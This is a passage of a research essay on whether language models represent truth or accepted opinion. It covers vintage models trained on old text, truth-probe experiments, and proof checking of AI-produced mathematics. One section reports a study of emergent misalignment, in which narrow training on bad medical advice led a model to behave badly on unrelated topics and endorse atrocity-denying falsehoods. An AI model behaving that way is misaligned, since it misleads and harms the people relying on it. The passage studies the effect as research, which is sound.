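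Abreu and colleagues tested a simple form of this. Suppose one expert knows who directed a film, and another knows where the director was born. Neither can say where the film's director was born, but a model trained on both might be able to. They trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts, together with 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert could have supplied. It correctly answered 34% of questions that combined different experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names tend to appear together. When it first wrote out the intermediate step, such as the director's name, it got more than 60% right.

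The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, so most of its failures came from not combining them. Writing out the steps makes combining them easier because the model can then use one fact at a time. Systems that reason at length before answering have an advantage at this over the small models in this experiment.

A valid deduction from true premises always leads to a true conclusion, but if a premise is false, the conclusion may be false too. In 1975 someone could have reasoned that an infection requires living bacteria, that no bacteria can live in the stomach, and that stomach ulcers are therefore not an infection. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is false because some bacteria can live in the stomach. Swanson's conclusion was also only a suggestion, since thinning the blood might not have been enough to help anyone, and it took a trial with patients to find out.

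### Measurements, tools and answers that can be checked

Some text, such as a weather station's log, depends on the world and very little on anyone's opinion. A model trained on many such logs could learn about the weather from measurements of it. Medical records contain observations of this kind too. In 1975 two British researchers, Steer and Colin-Jones, reported finding bacteria on the stomach lining of patients with gastric ulcers. They misidentified the species, but any reader who took their report seriously could have learned that the bacteria were there.

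Measurements can help only when someone has measured something relevant to the question, and a badly calibrated type of instrument can introduce the same error into many measurements. A model also has to use the observations to correct the opinions around them, but it can predict those opinions without correcting them. Researchers have begun to test whether vintage models, trained only on text from before a chosen date, can use the evidence of their time to reach later discoveries in physics.

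Tools let a model get information that was not in its training text, so the whole system is no longer limited to what that text contains. A calculator gives the right product of two large numbers even if most people would get it wrong. A thermometer or a camera provides information about the system's present surroundings. But much of what a search engine finds is more writing by people. In 1975, it would have returned thousands of articles blaming stress for ulcers. A system that could arrange biopsies and a trial of antibiotics could have found a bacterial cause, as Marshall and Warren later did.

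Developers can also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a procedure can check. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's attempts at writing a difficult program passes all the tests. Majority voting would probably discard that attempt, but this training reinforces it, and the model may come to write such programs correctly most of the time. In principle, it can learn methods that few people would have used.

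This works only if the model sometimes succeeds and the check is good. A check can miss errors, as when a sorting program passes tests on short lists but fails on long ones. For many questions, the only available check is an answer key written by people, and the key is still a matter of opinion even when the marking is automatic.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the clearest case in which a system can go beyond what people believe, because a proof can be checked step by step. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The function equals zero when *s* is −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of one half. The positions of these other zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed.

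For more than a century and a half, mathematicians referred to these zeros and knew what would make the hypothesis true, but did not know whether it was true. They had calculated more than ten trillion zeros and found them all on the line, but as menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out, checking individual zeros, however many, could not prove the claim for all of them. Mathematicians had good reason to be careful, because a standard estimate of the number of primes below a given value is too high in every case anyone has counted, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often.

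A student who had only heard of "the Riemann hypothesis" could refer to it by relying on mathematicians, and according to the accounts of inherited reference, a language model could too. Most experts thought the hypothesis was probably true, and a model trained on their writing would have given the same opinion. This opinion was right, but neither the experts nor the model could have ruled out an undiscovered nontrivial zero off the critical line.

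People had also specified exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to establish. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that included writing the hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. The statement became part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so anyone could use it to say precisely what the hypothesis claims without knowing whether it is true.

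On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

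The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in a joint statement, which the Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. They confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
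3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. The community put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's own and others that different people had written in different programming languages.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using different checkers matters. A small program called the kernel tests each step against basic logical rules. Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written separately. Using several checkers is therefore another form of pooling, and their errors are much closer to independent than those of people who learned from the same textbooks. Two of the checkers also come with mathematical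 proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

Truth-tracking needs a slightly different test in mathematics, because a true mathematical statement could not have been false. We can instead ask whether the same method would accept a false statement. A poll of mathematicians might well accept one, but a sound proof checker would not, even if every expert believed it and a model had written millions of lines supporting it.

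Proof can also overturn what experts believe. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Researchers had long assumed that the hypothesis was true and had built on it in fields from computational biology to database management (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). A model that only predicted what computer scientists would say about the hypothesis would have kept supporting it.

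Even a perfect checker proves only the formal statement it is given, and people still have to decide whether that is the claim they meant. The same article describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

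OpenAI described another result as a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of a famous problem about the mathematical basis of particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly says is not enough. A physicist who cites the proof as a solution to that part of the problem could be referring to the right theory and relying on a valid proof, but making a claim that the proof does not support.

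## Models trained only on old text

Most answers cannot be verified with a proof checker, so testing whether a model has gone beyond its sources requires claims on which accepted opinion was wrong. Vintage models, which are trained only on old text, suit this test because later research has exposed many mistakes that the writers of that text shared.

Nobody seems to have trained a model on text that ends in 1975, and copyright would make it difficult. Books and newspapers published before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States, so the training text for the best-known vintage models ends then or earlier.

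### Three vintage models

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. As of April 2026, they knew of no larger model trained only on old text. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on web pages. Talkie did worse than the twin on tests of knowledge, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two did about equally well on basic language and number tasks.

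*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of this text comes from books in Harvard's library. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla has trained some versions further in physics.

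### What was wrong with old beliefs

Around 1930 most American geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's proposal that the continents had moved. They were referring to the continents, which they had mapped and walked across, but they were wrong about the continents' history. If talkie's words inherit their reference from writers of that period, "Africa" and "South America" in its answers refer to the same landmasses as those names do today. An answer that the two were never joined would then be a false claim about those landmasses, and would contradict a modern textbook's claim about them. The ulcer example has the same structure.

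A test of talkie on continental drift would need a carefully worded claim. The physicist James Trefil points out that Wegener's theory included some false claims, such as that the average elevation of the continents would increase over time. It also lacked a mechanism, which plate tectonics later supplied. A model that rejected "Wegener's theory is correct" would be partly right, so "Africa and South America were once joined" is a better claim to test.

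The luminiferous aether is a different case because it does not exist. Nineteenth-century physicists used the word for a medium that they thought filled all of space and carried light waves. Like "phlogiston", "aether" refers to nothing, so GPT-1900 has no referent to inherit. But "light" in the same books does refer to light. If GPT-1900 writes that light from the sun reaches us in about eight minutes, it writes something true, even if its next sentence says that the aether carries that light. An inherited-reference account therefore predicts that one word in a sentence can refer while another fails to. Talkie is a poorer test of this than GPT-1900, because many physicists had given up the aether by 1930.

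In other cases, people could have worked out a truth from what they already knew, but hardly anyone had. George Boole published his algebra of logic in the middle of the nineteenth century, and in 1937 Claude Shannon showed that it describes circuits made of switches. Charles Peirce had described the connection in 1886, but in a private letter. The writer Robin Sloan asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond in some way to Boole's logic. It answered "I think not", saying that the propositions of logic are independent of anything electrical. One answer is not much evidence, and Sloan calls the test unfair because nobody has trained talkie to reason at length before it replies. An inherited-reference account implies that talkie can refer to circuits and to Boole's logic, and so could state the connection between them, but not that it will find that connection.

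Some claims belong in more than one group. Wegener's evidence from matching fossils and rocks was available in English from 1924. A reader at the time could have inferred from it that the continents had moved, as a few geologists did.

### Surprise at later events

The most common test of a vintage model measures the probability it gives to descriptions of historical events. Researchers call a description more "surprising" when this probability is lower, and they measure surprise in bits per byte. A byte is roughly one character, and each additional bit halves the probability.

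Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprisal, which is higher for text the model assigns a lower probability, rose after talkie's 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated between 1700 and 2025. For the version of talkie without conversational training, average surprisal rose from 1.138 bits per byte for events before its cutoff to 1.605 for later ones. It rose from 1.235 to 1.604 for TypewriterLM and from 1.455 to 2.038 for GPT-1900. For a 60-character description, talkie's increase is about 28 bits, which makes the later description roughly 270 million times less probable. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise over the same centuries.

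These results are good evidence that the models follow the text of their time. They are weaker evidence of error, because a model can be surprised by an event it has no belief about. Nobody in 1930 had a view about who would win the 1964 election. Some of the increase in surprise may also come from vocabulary, since a sentence about astronauts and television would be improbable under a model trained on old text even if it described an event people had expected.

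When asked directly, talkie does give opinions about the future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it predicted no second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and that it mentioned possible flashpoints, including one between China and Japan. Many people in 1930 would have said much the same. The prediction was wrong, but a careful reader of the evidence at the time could not have been sure of that.

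### Chronologic

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions, each with a description of its setting, built from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India, and its description specifies that the best answer will resemble what Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have written in 1922. The correct answer, taken from Basu's book, is that Indians themselves took the lead. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 British government report that credited Macaulay.

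The researchers scored models in two ways. In the first method, they checked whether a model gave the period answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In the second, the model wrote its own answer, and a modern model from the Claude family compared it with the period answer and, on harder questions, with several wrong ones. The percentages in the first two rows below can be compared with each other but not with those in the last two, which were scored differently.

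| Model and method | Filling in missing text | Writing in a given setting | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, by probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin, by probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie with conversational training, written answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, written answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie had the best overall score of the seven models tested by probability, and it easily beat its twin. In written answers it was far behind GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model that OpenAI trained on modern text.

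Chronologic rewards answers that fit the period, whether or not they are true. A question about the continents set in a 1925 geology textbook would reward a model for denying that they had moved. GPT-6 Astra could give that answer by representing what geologists of the time thought, without sharing their mistake, so its high scores show a good grasp of what others claimed. Talkie's advantage in probability shows that its expectations resemble those of old writers, but the benchmark does not separate opinions that turned out false from those that were right. Style also affects the probabilities. An 1888 medical textbook called the ventricular stroke the "real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model wrote "primary driver", and a model trained on old text would tend to favour the older phrase even if it had learned nothing about the heart.

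### Repeating an opinion and revising it

A model's statement that the continents are fixed may only reflect the balance of opinion in its training text. Its response to evidence against that opinion is more informative. When Burge's patient gave up his belief that he had arthritis in his thigh, he was relying on the doctor's word. A model that changed its answer after being given fossil evidence, without being told what geologists concluded, would instead be responding to evidence about the continents.

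Hla trained versions of GPT-1900 to do something like this in physics. The model card for one of them, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists four stages: training on text from before 1900, further training on physics texts, fine-tuning on physics questions and answers, and reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. These observations include radiation from hot bodies, radioactive decay, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not make them faster, which is hard to explain if light is simply a wave. The model has to reason about why the older theory fails.

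The card reports a "physics eval score" of 0.58 but gives neither a scale nor a score for the model before the last stage of training, so it is hard to tell how much the training achieved. Hla also picked the version from the point in training where it scored highest on the evaluation, which tends to inflate the score. The card recommends a later version, v11, as the best.

A more basic difficulty is that the last stage of training rewarded good reasoning about physics, and whoever designed the rewards knew how physics had turned out, so the rewards are a source of information from after 1900. If they favoured answers in which energy comes in packets, for example, the model could learn to give such answers without inferring them from the observations. A fair test would use problems from a part of physics that the rewards had not covered.

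An experiment on continental drift could avoid rewards. Researchers would first ask talkie how probable it is that Africa and South America were once joined. They would then describe the magnetic stripes that oceanographers later found in the sea floor, which form matching patterns on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, and ask again. Suppose the probability rose from 10% to 30%. If it also rose to 30% after an equally long passage about magnetism in a single continent, the result would mean little, because the model might just be responding to a hint that something was wrong. If it stayed at 10% after that second passage, the content of the evidence would probably have caused the rise after the first.

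Some evidence suggests that talkie can use new information in a prompt. Levine and colleagues showed it examples of programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after its cutoff, and asked it to write others. Given a function that shifts each letter of a message five places forward in the alphabet, it correctly wrote the one that shifts them back. This only required changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All of its successes were about this simple, and revising a theory about continents requires much more.

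### Why talkie and its twin may differ

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its cutoff. Several other differences could produce a result that looks like period belief, or hide one. Yakura and colleagues also warn that talking to a vintage model does not establish what people of the period believed.

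Modern text gets into the training data. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion version can give facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. The library catalogue gave later volumes the series' start date, so they passed the filter. An earlier version of TypewriterLM could give facts about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789, had the same dating problem.

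Such leaks matter most for truths that a model might have inferred. If talkie had connected circuits with Boole's logic, a single leaked page about computers could have been the reason. Luo and colleagues found that talkie with conversational training made correct, specific statements about only 0.9% of events after its cutoff and 53.3% of earlier events, so the low rate for later events may partly reflect poor recall. For TypewriterLM, the figures were 0.6% and 20.3%.

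Old text also has to be scanned, and software misreads many letters. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised that figure to 70%. Newer software reads old pages better, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Talkie's twin learned from text that was digital from the start, so talkie might fail at a chain of reasoning because of bad scans rather than because of what people believed in 1930.

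Size is a related problem. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. If talkie fails to infer from fossils that continents move, it may be too weak to draw inferences of that difficulty on any subject. Researchers could check this by testing it on problems of similar difficulty where the prevailing opinion of the period was right.

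The wording of the questions can also matter. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag in early nineteenth-century prose, changing cookies, for example, to biscuits baked at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

The training that turns a vintage model into a conversation partner often relies on modern models. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained talkie on Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of its replies, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last step used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The judge was supposed to rate how well talkie followed instructions, but it may also have given higher ratings to replies that agreed with its own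 training data. It certainly affected the style, since the 7-billion version ended up writing in the style of web lists. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted only replies built from the words of a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this", but modern models still helped to choose the examples. Researchers who want to know what a model learned from the old text alone would do better to test the version without conversational training.

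### What a truth probe might find

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have trained a truth probe on a vintage model. The closest studies use modern models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests them playing historical figures, and *Believe It or Not* tests them after further training on documents that assert false claims. These models had generally already learned the modern answers, whereas a vintage model would have been exposed to them only if later text had leaked into its training data.

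Such a study could train one probe on talkie and another on its twin, using claims that people judged the same way in 1930 as they do now, such as "Lisbon is in Portugal" and "Lisbon is not in Norway". It would then apply both probes to claims that people accepted in 1930 but now know to be false, and to truths that people rejected then. If talkie's probe labelled "Africa and South America were never joined" true and the twin's labelled it false, each probe would be following what the writers of its model's training text considered settled. If both labelled it false, the researchers would first have to search talkie's training text for leaked later text.

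Claims about the aether would allow a neater test on GPT-1900. Physicists in the 1890s would have accepted "The aether carries light" and rejected "The aether carries only sound". Neither is true, since there is no aether. If a probe consistently scored the accepted claims higher than the rejected ones, it could not be responding to their truth.

Claims about circuits could test whether talkie represents some truths that the writers of its training text had not stated. Two switches in a row let current through only if both are closed, which matches Boole's "and", not his "or". By 1930, hardly anyone had written "Switches in a row behave like Boole's 'and'" or the same sentence with "or", so accepted opinion could not explain why a probe scored one higher than the other. If the probe scored the true sentence higher in many such pairs, that would be evidence that talkie does represent such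 truths. Finding no difference would not settle the question, because talkie might just be too small.

A small artificial experiment suggests what the first comparison would show. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trains models on examples that each make two claims, both true in some examples and both random in the rest. This imitates people's tendency to be consistently reliable or consistently unreliable. Suppose half of the examples are truthful and a random claim has a 1% chance of being right. Before reading the first claim, a model should give the second a 50.5% chance of being true. If the first claim turns out to be true, that chance rises to about 99%. Tracking whether an example is truthful therefore helps the model predict what comes next, and a simple probe can detect this tracking.

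In 1930, most geologists who were right about volcanoes and glaciers rejected continental drift. If a model were trained only on text from that time, a probe trained on uncontroversial claims would probably label "the continents are fixed" as true. The artificial experiment cannot confirm this, because its false claims are random and its reliable speakers never make the same mistake.

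## Experiments on whether models represent truth or accepted opinion

### How a truth probe works

Researchers build a truth probe from statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write a few hundred to a few thousand statements, about half of them false, and label each one.
2. Run each statement through the language model and record the activations at one layer and one position, usually the last word or the full stop. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only activations near the end can reflect the whole statement.
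3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the labels from the recorded vectors. The classifier never receives the words themselves.
4. Apply the classifier to new statements, preferably about other subjects, and count how often its verdicts match the labels.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use an especially simple classifier. They subtract the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones. The result is a direction, and a statement's score depends on how far its vector lies along that direction. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and that the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would affect the score. A new statement with the vector (2.8, 5) would lie 90% of the way from the false average to the true one along this direction.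 The classifier would therefore label it true, even though its second number is unusual, perhaps because of the statement's subject.

A classifier with so many numbers available might find a pattern that training did not put there. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. With random weights, four kinds of probe scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one between 50% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the trained weights, all four did so 100% of the time. The pattern therefore comes from training, but this result does not establish what the pattern represents.

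### Early tests of answers and activations

Truth probes appealed to researchers partly because a model's answers may not match what it represents. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, had tested only models' answers. They wrote 817 questions, on subjects from health to finance, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues say this is to be expected if models learn false answers from their training text. But a model might give a false answer because it represents the claim as true, or only because people often write it.

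Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed to detect whether a model internally represents a sentence as true. They trained it on sentences about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, and tested it on scientific facts. It was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. Its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised that accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

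A probe could fail in this way if it had learned to detect words that are associated with each other. "Earth" and "orbit the sun" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't", so the probe would classify both versions as true. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably detected a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

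Marks and Tegmark tried to remove such features by training on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger LLaMA 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. They also checked whether their probes tracked only how probable a sentence was as text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country in the largest model was "France", which makes the sentence false. Across such negated sentences about cities, truth and probability correlated at −0.63. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sentences like these, while many of the truth probes did well.

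This is good evidence against the idea that truth probes only detect familiar strings of words, but not against the idea that they detect accepted opinion, because people can accept a claim that hardly anyone writes. For example, everyone who knows where Paris is would agree that it is not in Poland, though few have had a reason to say so.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing the activations would change the model's answers. They added a probe's direction to the activations for false translations and asked the model to label each one true or false. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 0.85 with a direction learned from statements about cities. However, it also reached 0.70 with a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, although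 the probe using that direction was poor at recognising truth. They could not explain this, though they noted that truth and probability were closely correlated for the translations. The experiment shows that these directions affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is specific to truth.

### Why some probes failed

Later researchers had more success with negation. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), describes a classifier that distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Their method accounts for a statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated) as well as its truth.

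Bao and colleagues argue that much of the problem came from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, passed on four for Llama 3.1 8B, and passed on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Any result above 50% counted as a pass, which is a low threshold. Still, the trend suggests that more capable models represent a sentence and its negation more consistently.

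A probe's reading also depends on the text that comes before a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put premises such as "Four children are playing in some water" before claims such as "The children are wet". The readings generally responded to relevant premises, as they should, but unrelated sentences and strings of random characters often changed them too. If researchers add a long prompt and the reading changes, some of the change may be unrelated to the prompt's content.

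Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether probes can recognize statements about things a model cannot have learned about. They invented words and used them in statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a good probe should classify as neither true nor false. They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using real and invented statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Common probes can only classify a statement as true or false, so the researchers added a statistical procedure that let the probes abstain. The probes still frequently and confidently classified invented statements as true or false, and they transferred poorly from one subject to another.

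Like "phlogiston", "Staakess" refers to nothing. A confident reading from a common probe therefore does not guarantee that the words in a statement refer to anything, let alone that the statement is true.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad blame the assumptions that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line, that researchers' labels match what the model has learned, and that the last token contains the model's judgment. Their probe has separate classes for true, false and neither, and examines every token. It transferred better, and its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. They add that a score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at reading it.

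### Models playing Darwin and Curie

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that the luminiferous aether carries light. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black (June 2026), examines whether the model also represents that claim as true. The 15 characters are ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

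For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. The main comparison is between falsehoods the character would have accepted, such as the claim about the aether written for Darwin, and falsehoods on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, a difference between them should reflect the character's opinions. The truth probe came from 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements, half of them true.

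The researchers gave the model a character in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the person. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model further on 300 questions answered in character. Open Character Training is more thorough. It uses a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and has the model describe itself as that character. For comparison, the researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The harmful examples in this case were bad medical advice.

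The researchers set the probe's scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also tested the model's behaviour. In one test, they replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" just after the model had asserted a false claim. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
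|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows are about falsehoods the character would have accepted. The shift of +0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and the behavioural figures in that row cover false claims on a wider range of topics. The rows therefore can't be used to compare how far each method moves the same belief. Still, persona fine-tuning barely changed the probe's readings, even though the model identified itself as the character in 98.4% of its answers. Falsehoods the character would have accepted ended up at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that both the character and modern readers accept.

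The challenge also invites epistemic deference, since it cites experts. A model that backs down might not have believed the claim, or it might have believed it and deferred. After persona fine-tuning, the model defended only 64.9% of the true statements from the character's time, so backing down is not a reliable sign that it represented a claim as false. But it defended true statements far more often than the character's false beliefs, which is consistent with the probe results.

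Taking on a character lowered the probe's scores in general, but less for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for other falsehoods. Giving Llama biographical facts about a figure increased the difference between the two kinds of falsehood by 0.88 on the probe's raw scale. Unrelated encyclopedia-style facts increased it by 0.33, so some of the effect came from the extra text rather than the character.

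Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a character would have accepted from those it would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate. They compared its direction with that of the truth probe using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was −0.003, no greater than expected from two random directions. The model's activations therefore contain information about which old claims a character would endorse, and this information is almost unrelated to what the truth probe measures.

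The second probe may have achieved its accuracy by recognising theories that were once popular, without representing what Darwin in particular would have said. Claude's instructions asked for genuine superseded theories in one category and included fabricated claims in the other. Even so, the truth probe gave low scores to claims such as those about the aether, which was once accepted physics. This counts against the idea that the truth probe detects anything that people have widely believed at some time.

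### What sounds true

Many true claims sound false, such as the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) used such claims to test whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. The paper studied two model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus, whose developers have released copies saved throughout training.

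Each prompt began with correctly labelled examples that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). The model then had to judge a claim that gives a misleading first impression. The test claims were 287 surprising truths, each preceded by eight examples, and 277 common misconceptions, each preceded by a hundred. A model that labelled claims by how true they sound would match the labels in the examples but do badly on the test claims.

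Wen and colleagues found that during training, models repeatedly switched between following what is true and following what sounds true, rather than steadily improving. The paper presents the accuracies for this only as graphs but gives exact figures for a similar switch in arithmetic. The answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. OLMo 3 32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

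Performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so the models had not become worse at everything. Averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings on the arithmetic test but did not remove them. The researchers suggest that general and superficial methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which kind the model uses.

These experiments tested models' answers, and a probe might give steadier results. But findings from one finished model may partly depend on when its developers stopped training it. The test also doesn't separate truth from expert opinion, since astronomers know about Mercury's day.

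### Inferring a degree of belief from answers

Smolin and Wilder studied belief without using activations. They inferred one number for each case, which predicted most of what capable models wrote about it. To test how well this carried over to new situations, they fitted their statistical model to answers in two of their three areas, such as kidney disease and the werewolf game, and used it to predict decisions in the third. The predictions were still accurate for the most capable models but much less so for weaker ones. Weaker models also changed their decisions when the same choice was worded differently, and were often more reluctant to act when acting meant placing a bet.

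For the best models, asking directly for a probability provided more than 90% of the predictive value of the number inferred from all the other answers. This makes such beliefs easy to measure, but they are not fixed. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. A probability may therefore describe a model at one point in a particular conversation better than it describes the model in general.

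### Who decides which statements are true

The truth-probe studies and the test of what sounds true need labels, and people can label statements only by what they now know. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, so they say they cannot distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed". Schouten and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took their labels from databases of places, medicines and word meanings. Sturgeon and colleagues asked for statements that were false by "modern scientific/historical consensus" and excluded anything still open to debate.

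The first three claims below come from these studies. The last is what a similar study might have used in 1975.

| Claim | Opinion or impression that might mislead | Experts at the time of the study | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves | Darwin would accept it | False | False |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury | It sounds false | True | True |
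| The city of Mâcon is located in France | None | True | True |
| Stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers | None | True | True |

The last two columns agree in every row, although the final label is wrong. Apart from mistakes in labelling, they agree throughout these studies, because the researchers took their labels from present-day knowledge and avoided controversial claims. Such data can show that a probe does not simply follow Darwin's opinions or first impressions, but not whether it follows the truth or present-day expert opinion, because both would produce the same scores. Adding more statements of the same kind would not help, as with the 920 agreed claims in the earlier example of a thousand.

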